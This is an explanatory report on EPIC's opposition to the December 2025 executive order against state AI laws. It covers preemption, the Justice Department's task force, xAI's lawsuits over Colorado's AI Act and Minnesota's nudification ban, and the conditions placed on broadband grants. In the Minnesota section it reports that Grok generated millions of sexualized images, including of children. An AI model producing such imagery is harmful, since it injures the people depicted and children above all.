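# EPIC's Opposition to the December 2025 Executive Order on State AI Laws

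## What the order says, and who opposed and supported it

US President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on December 11, 2025 to counter state laws on artificial intelligence (AI). He told federal agencies to challenge such laws in court, withhold some broadband money from states that keep them, and look for federal rules that could override them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit research and advocacy group in Washington, objected the next day. EPIC has worked on privacy, free expression and democratic values since 1994, and stresses on its *About Us* page that it has no clients, customers or shareholders.

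The central issue in the dispute is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. A valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, or that enters a field Congress has reserved for the federal government. Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law through regulations, but only where Congress has authorized those regulations. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, so it does not bind state legislatures. The law firm Loeb & Loeb, in *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2025), says that only Congress can legislate to override the states, so Trump used other means. State AI laws already in force remained in force after he issued the order on December 11.

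### Two failed moratoriums

Congress can displace state AI laws, but it twice declined to do so in 2025. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted that summer's budget bill to include a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing AI laws, with a loss of federal funding for states that enforced them anyway. EPIC campaigned against it, and its executive director, Alan Butler, called it "a gift to Big Tech". In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by another Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, that removed the moratorium. According to Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, Cruz said in September that the idea was "not at all dead", and in November both Trump and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, endorsed it. Scalise hoped to attach a version to the annual defense authorization bill,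 which Congress treats as must-pass.

The attempt to put the moratorium in the defense bill also failed. Butler says the bipartisan leaders drafting the bill and the wider Senate did not want it, and prominent Republican governors opposed it. Republican leaders confirmed on December 2 that they had left it out, as PYMNTS reported in *State AI Moratorium Dropped From Defense Authorization Bill* (2025). Trump signed the order nine days later. Butler reads the order as an implicit admission that the moratorium could not pass, and the timing makes that hard to dispute.

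### The order's reasons and tools

Trump gave three reasons for the order in its text, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). First, he argued that state-by-state regulation "by definition" creates 50 different regimes and makes compliance harder, especially for start-ups. Second, he argued that state laws increasingly require companies to build "ideological bias" into their models. His only example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination (unlawful unequal treatment or effect produced by an automated system), which he said "may even force AI models to produce false results". Third, he argued that some state laws intrude on interstate commerce by regulating conduct beyond the state's borders. The order contains no estimate of what any state law costs.

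The tools are these:

- The Attorney General must set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, with no job except to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework.
- The Secretary of Commerce must publish an evaluation within 90 days that names "onerous" state AI laws and picks out those the Task Force should look at.
- The Commerce Department must also declare states with laws on that list ineligible, as far as federal law allows, for the "non-deployment" funds of the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program, meaning grant money not needed for building networks.
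- Every agency must consider whether it can reserve its discretionary grants for states that have no such law, or that sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasts.
- The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must open a proceeding to consider a single national standard for what companies report and disclose about their AI models, which would override any state law that conflicts with it.
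- The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain in a policy statement when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".
- Two White House advisers, David Sacks (AI and crypto) and Michael Kratsios (science and technology), must draft a recommendation to Congress for a national framework that preempts conflicting state laws.

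Only the last of these comes with exemptions. Sacks and Kratsios may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on most data center questions, or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. At the signing, Sacks implied that the protection was wider, saying of children's safety, "We're not pushing back on that" (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). In *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, correctly notes that nothing in the text stops the Task Force from suing over a child safety law, or Commerce from withholding money because of one. Sacks was describing how the administration meant to behave, and a later official could drop that assurance without amending the order.

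### EPIC's case

EPIC's first complaint was that the order contained so little AI policy. In its December 12 statement, *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation* (2025), EPIC said that Trump had alluded to risks to security, individual rights and children but offered no solutions. Butler called the order "exactly the opposite of what our country needs right now". Calli Schroeder, a senior counsel, listed problems to solve instead, including privacy, children's mental well-being, and economic and environmental instability. Caitriona Fitzgerald, the deputy director, argued that Congress could set a national standard "without taking away state authority".

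John Davisson, EPIC's director of litigation, wrote on social media that the order did not "identify any legal authority that would allow the Executive to preempt state laws", a remark EPIC reposted under *Trump signs executive order on 'national framework' for AI regulation* (2025). Davisson was right. The order cites statutes for Commerce's advisory role, the broadband program and the FTC's powers, but none of them lets the president displace a state law. In the December 15 essay, Butler went further, taking each of the order's tools in turn and arguing that the Justice Department, Commerce, the FCC and the FTC mostly lack the power to do what Trump asked of them.

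Apart from the question of legal authority, EPIC thinks the policy is bad and would think so even if Congress enacted it. Fitzgerald said states legislate because they see harms and "Congress's failure to act". In the Associated Press article *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states* (Bedayn, 2025), Schroeder gave the example of AI systems that now help decide who gets a job interview or a home loan. An applicant can ask a human decision-maker which factors counted but cannot ask the AI, and half the time, Schroeder said, its programmers could not answer either. The more ambitious state proposals would require companies to disclose more and assess the risk of discrimination.

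Butler then argues that it is useful for many states to try their own laws. California passed more than a dozen technology laws in 2025, and Colorado, Utah and others have passed their own. Legislators can see how laws work in other states and copy or avoid them. Butler's rule for regulating complex systems is to start small and keep learning. A moratorium with no replacement does the opposite, because it stops the learning before anyone has proposed a national rule.

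In response to the industry's complaint about cost, Butler writes that there is "no evidence" that AI companies cannot comply with existing laws, or that they lack a voice in state politics, given the hundreds of millions of dollars they have put into political action committees. If Congress wants national rules, it can write a federal floor, a minimum standard that states may exceed. Fitzgerald said federal law had done this "time and again".

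The historical claim in this argument is well supported. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out in *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* that Congress has been working on a comprehensive privacy law for more than 20 years. States told to wait for Congress therefore have reason to expect a long delay.

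The weaker part of the argument is the idea of states as laboratories. The phrase goes back to Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932, in a passage Mehta quotes, that a state could try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". Supporters of the order deny that this is true of AI. A developer that sells one model nationwide may find it easier to build the model to the strictest state's rules, which then affect people in the other 49 states. A federal floor would not prevent this, since California could still set stricter rules. Fitzgerald's proposal answers the charge that EPIC wants no national standard, but it will not satisfy someone who objects to 50 different standards.

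### The case for the order

Sacks had made this argument before the signing, in a December 8 post on X that MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy site, quotes at length. He argued that a company that develops a model in one state, trains it in a second, runs it in a third and delivers it over national networks is clearly engaged in interstate commerce, which the Constitution's framers meant the federal government to regulate. He also told Republican states with their own plans for AI that their laws would have "limited effectiveness" while California had the most market power and the closest ties to the industry.

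After the signing, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expanded on the same worry in *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets*, calling it the "Sacramento effect". The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), puts it more bluntly, saying that the most restrictive states must not "dictate national AI policy". It also counts more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures and predicts that lower compliance costs would help new companies enter the market. It warns that American firms face restrictions their foreign competitors do not, and quotes Trump saying that China will "easily catch us" without one federal standard.

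Two days before the signing, Cruz posted that opponents of the plan "would cede ground to China", according to Roll Call's *With executive order, Trump moves to undo state AI laws* (2025). Wichita Liberty's *Trump Signs Executive Order Centralizing AI Regulation Under Federal Control* summarizes his remarks at the ceremony, where he compared the order to President Bill Clinton's light-touch approach to the internet. Cruz said that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993, and that the American one is now more than 50 percent larger thanks to technology and shale energy. This is weak evidence, because Cruz himself gives part of the credit to shale and the comparison cannot isolate the effect of internet policy. The Clinton administration also made that policy together with Congress, according to R Street, while Trump acted without Congress.

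The most careful defense came from Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors light regulation. In *The White House AI Order Sends the Right Message*, Castro (2025) argues that a general-purpose technology depends on national scale and that conflicting state rules break up the market. Castro sees the order as a way to make federal inaction harder to sustain: "That pressure is intentional—and overdue." Castro praises Commerce's evaluation because it would judge state laws on their merits and might find some worth learning from, but concedes that executive action alone "cannot resolve the issue". R Street says that Congress must eventually act, as does the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (2025).

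The better-informed supporters agree with EPIC that a national framework has to come from Congress. But Castro and R Street want federal agencies to pressure the states until Congress acts, while Butler wants the states left alone until Congress has something to replace their laws. Trump's account of the order fits neither position. He said companies seeking approvals "have to come to one source," but the order creates no federal approval process, and R Street says it is not a single rule for AI.

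The charge of ideological bias is the weakest part of the supporters' case. Both Trump and Sacks illustrated it with "Black George Washington", a reference to images in which Google's Gemini model depicted historical figures as ethnically diverse. Google released the image feature in February 2024 and Colorado enacted its discrimination law that May, so the law did not cause the problem at Google.

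### Allies and state officials

Much of the opposition that news reports cited around the signing predated the order, and some of it concerned proposed legislation instead. In May 2025, attorneys general of 40 states and territories, from both parties, asked Congress to drop the ten-year moratorium. In November, another bipartisan group of attorneys general wrote against putting a moratorium in the defense bill. They cited scams, "delusional" chatbot outputs and AI tools that engage children inappropriately, and they warned that states would lose the ability to respond quickly to new risks, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). A letter from 280 state lawmakers, which MLex covered in *280 US state lawmakers say Congress shouldn't preempt their AI laws* (2025), explicitly used the "laboratories of democracy" argument. These letters are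 good evidence that state officials of both parties wanted to keep their powers, but they all opposed an act of Congress, so they don't show whether Trump's particular tools are lawful.

Other critics responded to a draft of the order that leaked in November. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology policy, called the draft illegal. Its senior policy advocate, Nat Purser, agreed with Trump on wanting "one Federal Standard" but said only Congress could enact it. Colorado's Democratic attorney general, Phil Weiser, warned congressional leaders that the state would sue if Trump signed the order. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, feared that states would lose the power to protect their citizens and free speech. The draft was close to the final text but lacked its exemptions for child safety, data centers and state procurement.

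Reactions to the signed order split along similar lines. Conner's main concern is coercion. A state may need months or years to win in court, and legislators who know this may drop a bill or stop enforcing a law. Conner suspects that this was at least part of the order's purpose, and urges states to sue together at once and ask for a preliminary injunction. In *Statement on Trump's Executive Order on Blocking State AI Laws*, Ruth Whittaker of the center-left group Third Way focuses more on sequence and wants Congress to set safety standards before dealing with the patchwork of state laws. Mehta is closer to the order's supporters and calls preemption "a worthwhile goal", provided that real federal rules come with it.

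EPIC's position differs somewhat from Whittaker's and Mehta's, since its preferred federal law would let states add their own rules, but the difference is smaller than the slogans make it seem. Butler writes without hostility about earlier bipartisan talks on a federal privacy law that would have set a national standard while preserving state authority outside its scope.

State officials were mostly defiant. California State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat who wrote the state's 2025 AI safety law, promised to "see them in court" if the administration tried to enforce the order. Connecticut's Senate leader, Martin Looney, also a Democrat, said the state would press ahead with broad regulation. On the right, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon blamed Sacks, writing in a text message to the news site Axios that Sacks had "face-planted twice" in Congress and now "completely misleads the President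 on preemption" (*Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*, 2025).

### The evidence on compliance costs

Supporters base their claim about costs mainly on the number of state AI bills and laws. "We have over 1,000 bills going through state legislatures to regulate AI," Sacks said at the signing, and he said more than 100 had passed, a quarter of them in California, New York and Illinois. The numbers are about right. Mehta gives the same totals for 2025, and the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), which opposes preemption, counts around 100 measures in 38 states. But companies don't have to comply with a bill until it becomes law, and many of the laws are narrow, such as those that ban deepfakes in elections or govern a state's own use of AI. Citing the International Association of Privacy Professionals, Bedayn reports that only four states had set AI rules across the private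 sector: Colorado, California, Utah and Texas. As Bedayn describes them, those laws limit some data collection and require more transparency, which is far less than the "50 different approvals" Trump mentioned in his speech.

State laws can also differ without contradicting one another. Sacks wrote that state regimes were already in contradiction. According to MRC Free Speech America's account of his post, he named California, Colorado and Illinois and complained that all three penalize algorithmic discrimination. Three states pursuing the same aim are a poor example of conflict, though a company may dislike the policy.

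The opponents' evidence is also incomplete, because it is about large, rich companies. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), an essay on Schneier on Security, notes that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs all cope with local rules, and that AI companies already follow European Union rules much stricter than any state's. The California Attorney General's Office (2025) told Congress before the signing that the state is home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies in spite of its regulations, but California's lead in the industry began long before its AI laws. Butler points to the industry's political spending. None of this evidence shows what a ten-person start-up pays to follow the rules of four states, and start-ups are the firms Trump named in the order and Sacks defended on television the next day.

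Mehta has the best evidence on that question, and it supports both sides. State privacy and data breach laws, which also multiplied while Congress did nothing, have imposed "a significant compliance burden", especially on small businesses and start-ups. Mehta expects state AI laws to eventually cause similar problems, but finds little evidence that they had significantly affected the pace of AI development by December 2025, and calls the order's urgency false.

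Butler's "no evidence" claim is therefore fair for big developers but too strong for small firms, where the privacy laws give reason for concern. The supporters' forecast is plausible, and it could be enough for a law that Congress might debate over a year or two. But Trump acted on it at once, using lawsuits and withheld grants against existing laws. That calls for proof of present harm, which neither the order nor the fact sheet provides.

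## Lawsuits against state AI laws

On January 9, 2026, one day before the order's first deadline, the Attorney General set up the AI Litigation Task Force in a Department of Justice memo to staff, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The Attorney General or a designee chairs the task force, and the Associate Attorney General is vice chair. Its members come from the Solicitor General's office, the Civil Division and the department's leadership offices.

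The memo repeats the order's three grounds for a challenge. The Task Force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful". In the order, the last ground covers any law that is unlawful "in the Attorney General's judgment". This lets the department choose its targets freely, but judges still decide for themselves whether a law is valid.

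### The interstate commerce argument

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long read this as also limiting the states, even where Congress has passed no law, a limit called the dormant commerce clause. A state most clearly violates it by favoring its own businesses over those of other states. In September 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that some state AI laws also violate it because they burden interstate commerce too heavily.

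The main obstacle to this argument is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision. California had banned the sale of pork from farms that kept breeding pigs in cramped pens. Nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere had to change their barns or lose the California market. Pork producers argued that a state may not control conduct outside its borders. The justices unanimously refused to adopt a general rule against state laws with such effects, and a majority upheld the dismissal of the suit. An AI developer that changes a model nationwide to satisfy Colorado is in much the same position as an Iowa pig farmer who rebuilds a barn to satisfy California.

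Under an older Supreme Court test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), judges may still strike down even a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In that case, Arizona had required growers to pack their cantaloupes inside the state, simply to help the reputation of Arizona growers. In *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, a commentary on the leaked draft for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) doubts that this test would help the Task Force. State AI safety laws have a much weightier purpose than the Arizona rule did. To strike one down, a judge would have to decide that it does little for safety, which Bullock thinks is a policy question for legislatures.

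Bullock calls the commerce argument "legally meritless" against the laws named in the draft. That goes a little too far. Six of the nine justices in *Ross* kept the *Pike* test, and four would have let the pork producers continue their case. A company with good evidence that one state's law forced it to retrain a model for the whole country could at least get a judge to weigh the law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. The company would probably still lose, unless the state had also favored its own companies.

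The second ground, preemption by existing federal regulations, is even weaker. Bullock points out that there are few federal AI regulations that could preempt state laws, and that companies could have brought such claims without waiting for the Justice Department.

### Can the United States sue a state over its law?

According to Butler, a court should not reach these arguments in a suit by the United States, which has neither standing (a concrete injury that a court can remedy) to challenge state laws on the books nor a cause of action (a legal right to bring the claim). Butler wrote in the December 15 essay that companies usually raise the order's grounds as defenses when a state accuses them of breaking its law, though a company might also use them to ask for an injunction against future enforcement. Butler therefore expected the department to join companies' lawsuits, as it had in a 2025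 case about California's emissions standards. In such a lawsuit, the department could support the company's arguments but would have no special influence over the court.

The Justice Department generally does not have to wait for a company to challenge a state law before suing. In July 2010 it sued Arizona over an immigration law that had not yet taken effect. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down three of the four provisions in dispute in that case, *United States v. Arizona*. In 2018 the department sued California over its net neutrality law within hours of the governor signing it, though the next administration dropped the case.

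In both cases, however, the department claimed that the state law conflicted with federal law: immigration statutes in Arizona, and an FCC decision in California. The injury to the United States was interference with its own rules. No comparable body of federal AI law exists, so an AI case might look more like *United States v. Texas*. In that case, the department sued in 2021 over a state abortion law, relying largely on the constitutional rights of private citizens. The Supreme Court agreed to decide whether the United States could bring the suit, then dismissed the case without answering. For a commerce claim, the department could cite *In re Debs* (1895), in which the Court let the government obtain an injunction against a rail strike that obstructed interstate commerce and the mail. Whether the department can bring an AI suit is less settled than Butler suggests, and its bigger problem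 may be winning once a judge agrees to hear the case.

The administration has sued states on other subjects. In August, Birkeland (2026) reported the dismissal of one such suit in *US District judge dismisses Trump administration lawsuit against Colorado over voter rolls*. In October, the administration sued California over alleged noncitizens on its voter rolls, according to the Progressive State Leaders Committee's *Cases*, a list of litigation involving state attorneys general. Both suits were about how states handle voter records, so neither shows that the department could challenge a state AI law in the same way.

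Butler's argument has been a good forecast. As of early December 2026, the department appears not to have filed its own lawsuit against any state AI law. It did act in Colorado and Minnesota, but Elon Musk's AI company xAI had already sued in both states.

### The Colorado case

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed SB 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, in May 2024 but said he had reservations. The act covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make or substantially influence decisions about education, jobs, lending, housing, insurance, healthcare, legal services or essential government services. Developers of these systems, and the "deployers" that use them, had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination.

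The Act also required developers to give deployers information about training data, known risks and bias testing, and to report discrimination risks to the state's attorney general. Deployers had to run a risk management program, assess each system at least once a year, tell consumers when AI played a part in a decision about them, and notify the attorney general within 90 days of finding that a system had discriminated. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, notes that some deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from some of these duties, but not from notifying consumers. None of the duties took effect, because legislators postponed the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, and replaced the Act before then.

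xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), an alert from a law firm, sets out four main claims:

- **Free speech:** xAI would have to redesign or retrain its Grok model to express Colorado's views on fairness.
- **Interstate commerce:** the Act applied to any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the company built or ran it.
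- **Vagueness:** terms such as "reasonable care" and "algorithmic discrimination" did not tell companies what they had to do.
- **Equal protection:** the Act exempted AI systems used to increase diversity or "redress historical discrimination", which xAI said wrote racial classifications into law.

On April 24 the Justice Department asked to intervene in the lawsuit, which would make it a party, and the court agreed. PPC Land describes this as the first time the federal government had directly joined a case against a state AI law. The department relied on 42 U.S.C. 2000h-2, a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that lets the Attorney General intervene once someone else has sued in federal court over a denial of equal protection based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Attorney General must certify that the case is "of general public importance", and Todd Blanche,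 then acting Attorney General, did so the same day.

The statute explains why the department argued only equal protection and not xAI's other claims. It also closely fits Butler's prediction, since the department can act under it only after another party has sued. But the statute entitles the United States to the same relief as if it had started the case, so the department could file its own complaint and ask for its own injunction as well as support xAI's arguments.

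The first of the department's two arguments was that Colorado compelled discrimination. The department said a company that can be liable for its system's unequal results will adjust the system until the results even out, and that in hiring or admissions, a gain for one group is a loss for another. PPC Land repeats the complaint's example of a hiring tool that accidentally disadvantages white applicants by favoring certain zip codes or names. The department said the developer would have to make the tool more favorable to white applicants, and so less favorable to others.

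That example is weaker than it looks because the developer could reduce the disparity by stopping the tool from using zip codes and names, without giving anyone points for race. The department also said that the Act imposed liability on "statistics alone", although the Act's central duty was to take reasonable care. The department's argument would reach far beyond AI, because federal employment law has long allowed claims over practices with unequal effects, even when the employer did not intend to discriminate. Barnes & Thornburg warn that a win for the department could limit what federal agencies, as well as states, may require.

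The second argument, against the diversity exemption, was stronger. The Supreme Court has become very skeptical of racial preferences, and the exemption clearly favored some uses of race over others. Even so, a judge who agreed might have struck down the exemption and kept the rest of the Act.

Neither argument used the two grounds that Trump named in the order. Both arguments fit under "otherwise unlawful", and Bullock had not listed equal protection among the leading theories in November. The Task Force's role in the case is uncertain. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) note in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, an analysis from the law firm Jenner & Block, that the department's press release did not mention the Task Force. That release, the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*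 (2026), quotes the heads of the Civil Division and the Civil Rights Division. The January memo gives the Civil Rights Division no seat on the Task Force, though it lets the Attorney General add members. However, the complaint quotes the order, in which Trump singled out only one state law, Colorado's.

After the department joined, xAI agreed not to ask for a preliminary injunction until Weiser had finished writing rules under the Act, and Weiser agreed not to enforce the Act against xAI until the court ruled on that request. The agreement did not cover other companies, which still faced the June 30 start date.

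On May 14, SB 26-189 repealed and replaced the Act. Companies have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the new law, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The repeal came 20 days after the intervention, and xAI had agreed to hold back its request for an injunction, so no court had tested the equal protection arguments. A repeal usually makes a challenge to the old law moot, unless the plaintiffs amend their complaints to challenge the new one. It is unclear whether xAI and the department have done so.

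### Did the lawsuit change Colorado's law?

Colorado was trying to change the Act well before xAI sued. According to Bullock, Polis disliked the Act so much that he had supported federal preemption of state AI laws to get rid of it. On March 17, more than three weeks before the lawsuit, a working group that Polis had convened published amendments that would remove the duty to reduce algorithmic discrimination. Legislators were preparing their third attempt to rewrite the Act when the department intervened, according to the Miami Herald's *Justice Department joins Elon Musk company's lawsuit against Colorado AI regulations* (2026). Groups in favor of AI regulation had also criticized the Act, according to the same article, so the pressure for a new law did not come only from the industry.

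Still, the lawsuit probably made a rewrite of the Act somewhat more likely in 2026, though it cannot have started the effort. By April 24 no legislator had introduced the working group's proposal, and earlier efforts had produced only a delay. Two well-funded opponents in federal court gave legislators another reason to finish, but they already had a pressing one, because their regular session ends in May and the Act was due to take effect in June. Conner had warned that states would drop their AI laws rather than fight the administration for years. Colorado is the closest example so far, but a poor one, because its own governor wanted the law changed.

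### The Minnesota case

Minnesota is a better test of how far the department will go, because its legislators voted almost unanimously for their law, HF 1606. It bans AI "nudification" tools, which generate realistic images of a person's intimate parts that the original picture did not show. Governor Tim Walz, a Democrat, signed it in May 2026, and it took effect on August 1 with penalties of $500,000 per violation.

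xAI sued on July 27, arguing that the ban violates the First Amendment, and two days later asked for an order to block it. The judge refused on July 31. xAI had waited almost three months after Walz signed the law, and the judge said such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate", according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page that tracks the case.

In mid-August the department filed a statement of interest, which allows the government to give its views in a lawsuit without becoming a party. The government needs neither standing nor a cause of action to file one. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department cited the order and argued that Minnesota defines intimate parts more broadly than federal law does. The department said Minnesota's ban would cover an AI-generated image of "a shirtless man in a swimming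 pool". It also warned states against "excessive measures that hinder American national and economic security".

The security argument is hard to take seriously when applied to a ban on fake nude images. The complaint about the definition is stronger. States may generally go further than federal law, so a broader definition does not in itself create a conflict, but it could restrict more speech than the First Amendment allows. In Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), Mike Masnick, who has little sympathy for xAI, also saw "real problems" with how broadly Minnesota wrote the ban.

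Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, asked the court to dismiss the case and cited the sexualized images Grok had already generated. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which studies online abuse, estimated that Grok generated 3 million such images in 11 days after xAI launched a photo-editing feature, including about 23,000 of children.

On September 4 the judge again refused to block the ban, despite the department's support for xAI. The judge relied mainly on xAI's delay and also found no irreparable harm, but did not say whether the ban violates the First Amendment. xAI appealed the same day. The result is consistent with Butler's view that the department has no special influence over a court, although it would be stronger evidence if the judge had ruled on the department's arguments.

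The order's exception for child safety applies only to the recommendation to Congress, as Conner had warned, so it did not stop the department from siding with xAI. Minnesota's ban covers images of adults as well as children, but protecting children is clearly part of its purpose.

### The Task Force becomes part of a larger one

In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to lead its work on crimes and lawsuits involving AI. The name follows a September order in which Trump told agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in official documents. The new group will pursue foreign states, criminal gangs and companies that use AI for fraud. It will also absorb the AI Litigation Task Force, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*. Stanciuc cites a report by the news site Nextgov on an internal memo that Blanche, by then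 Attorney General, wrote on October 13.

Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, whose office held the old unit's vice chair position, is one of the new group's two leaders. The merger is somewhat inconsistent with the order, which made challenging state AI laws the Task Force's "sole responsibility". So far the larger group's public work has been about companies. On December 3 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who assess compliance programs at companies that develop or use AI.

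### Suing over the order itself

Weiser had warned that Colorado would sue if Trump signed the order. The Colorado Attorney General's *Defending Colorado* counts 80 lawsuits by his office against the administration as of September 8, 2026, with 45 successes so far and 8 failures. But no state or advocacy group appears to have challenged the order itself by early December 2026.

One likely reason is ripeness, the rule that courts do not decide disputes that depend on events that may never happen. The order does not itself cancel any state law or fine anyone, and officials must carry it out "consistent with applicable law". A state that sued on the first day would have asked a judge to guess which laws the Justice Department would attack and on what grounds. In *Trump v. New York* (2020), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a presidential census memo for a similar reason, since nobody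 yet knew how the Commerce Department would carry it out. The Task Force's lawsuits are an especially weak basis for an early challenge, because a state can defend its law in the same court once the Justice Department attacks it.

The order's threats to withhold federal grants could allow states to challenge it earlier. In 2017 a federal judge blocked part of a Trump order telling officials to withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities and counties, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. The administration had not yet withheld any money, but the judge found the threat was already disrupting local budgets. A state suing over its AI laws would need similar evidence that it stood to lose particular funds.

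## Withholding broadband money from states

The order's main financial threat concerns broadband grants, and it depends on two documents due by March 11, 2026. The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state AI laws, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, must issue a policy notice applying the penalty. A state cannot become ineligible for non-deployment funds until the list exists.

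Trump left Commerce a lot of freedom in choosing which laws to list. The order's text in the Federal Register doesn't define "onerous" beyond conflict with its general policy on AI. The list must at least include laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. In March, NTIA's chief of staff, Brooke Donilon, said the agency wanted to target only a "handful" of laws that directly affect AI development, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

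The order also required other agencies to consider, but not necessarily adopt, similar conditions on their discretionary grants. Under such conditions, a state could lose money if the Task Force challenged its law, even if Commerce never listed it. The Justice Department could therefore put a state's grants at risk by suing, before any judge had ruled. No agency appears to have adopted such a condition because of the order.

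### How BEAD divides its money

Congress created BEAD in the 2021 infrastructure law and set each state's share by a formula in the U.S. Code section *Grants for broadband deployment*. Each state gets at least $100 million. A tenth of the program's $42.45 billion is divided among states according to how many of the country's hardest-to-reach unserved locations they have. Most of the rest is divided in proportion to each state's share of all unserved locations, which are those without reliable service of at least 25 megabits per second for downloads and 3 for uploads.

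NTIA must approve a state's plans before the state can spend its share. If a state does not use its full share by the deadline, NTIA must give the remainder to other states with approved plans, again by formula. States can spend the money on building networks, mapping, helping people get online, and "any use determined necessary" by the head of NTIA to serve the program's goals. NTIA's original rules allowed workforce training, telehealth and cybersecurity.

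In June 2025 NTIA restructured the program. It dropped a preference for fiber-optic cable, along with labor and climate rules from the Biden administration, and made states run a new round of bidding that favored the cheapest projects. It also withdrew its approval for non-deployment uses such as digital literacy classes. Lower costs left about $21 billion, half the program's funding, with no approved use.

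Arielle Roth, who heads NTIA, describes this money as savings. Four House Democrats disagreed in a June 11 letter from the Office of Rep. McClain Delaney (2026), calling the funds "state allocations—not discretionary federal reserves". The label matters because NTIA could more easily attach new conditions to money it had saved than to money Congress had already assigned. The statute supports the House members' position, since it requires NTIA to pass unused money to other states by formula and does not mention a separate pool for savings.

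### Does Commerce have the power?

In a brief argument for EPIC, Butler asked whether federal law lets Commerce limit the funds in this way and answered that "we can assume not", because Cruz's bill had mainly aimed to impose the same restriction through legislation. The Senate text of June 2025 did make a ten-year moratorium a condition of receiving BEAD money, according to *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, a document from Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee.

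But the inference is weak. Legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency may already have, to remove doubt or to make the agency use it. And judges usually give little weight to failed bills when they interpret an older law. The order also cites 47 U.S.C. 1702(e)–(f), the parts of the BEAD statute on approving state plans and on permitted uses of the money, although Butler wrote that it "doesn't specify" whether federal law allows the limits.

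The administration has a serious argument based on those provisions. Under subsection (e), NTIA may approve a plan only if the proposed use of funds is in "the public interest" and "effectuates the purposes" of the statute. AI services need fast connections and give people a reason to buy them. If state laws hold back those services, fewer people will use the networks that BEAD pays for, so NTIA could conclude that giving that state more money is not in the public interest. The order directed NTIA to draw this link between state AI laws and BEAD in its notice.

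The argument is strongest for uses that Congress did not list, such as telehealth, because those uses depend on the head of NTIA finding them necessary. Former NTIA general counsel Sean Conway said the statute gives the agency's head a lot of leeway and that a challenge on that point could be difficult, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2025).

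Brian McGrail, a former Commerce Department adviser who is policy lead and senior counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, made the most detailed case against the administration. In *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, McGrail (2026) argues that "public interest" refers to a state's spending plan, not its other policies. The phrase appears next to a requirement that the plan fit the permitted uses, nearly all of which concern internet connections. NTIA can therefore reject a plan because it costs too much or serves people who already have broadband. If it could also refuse money because it disliked a state's AI law, it could override the formula Congress wrote.

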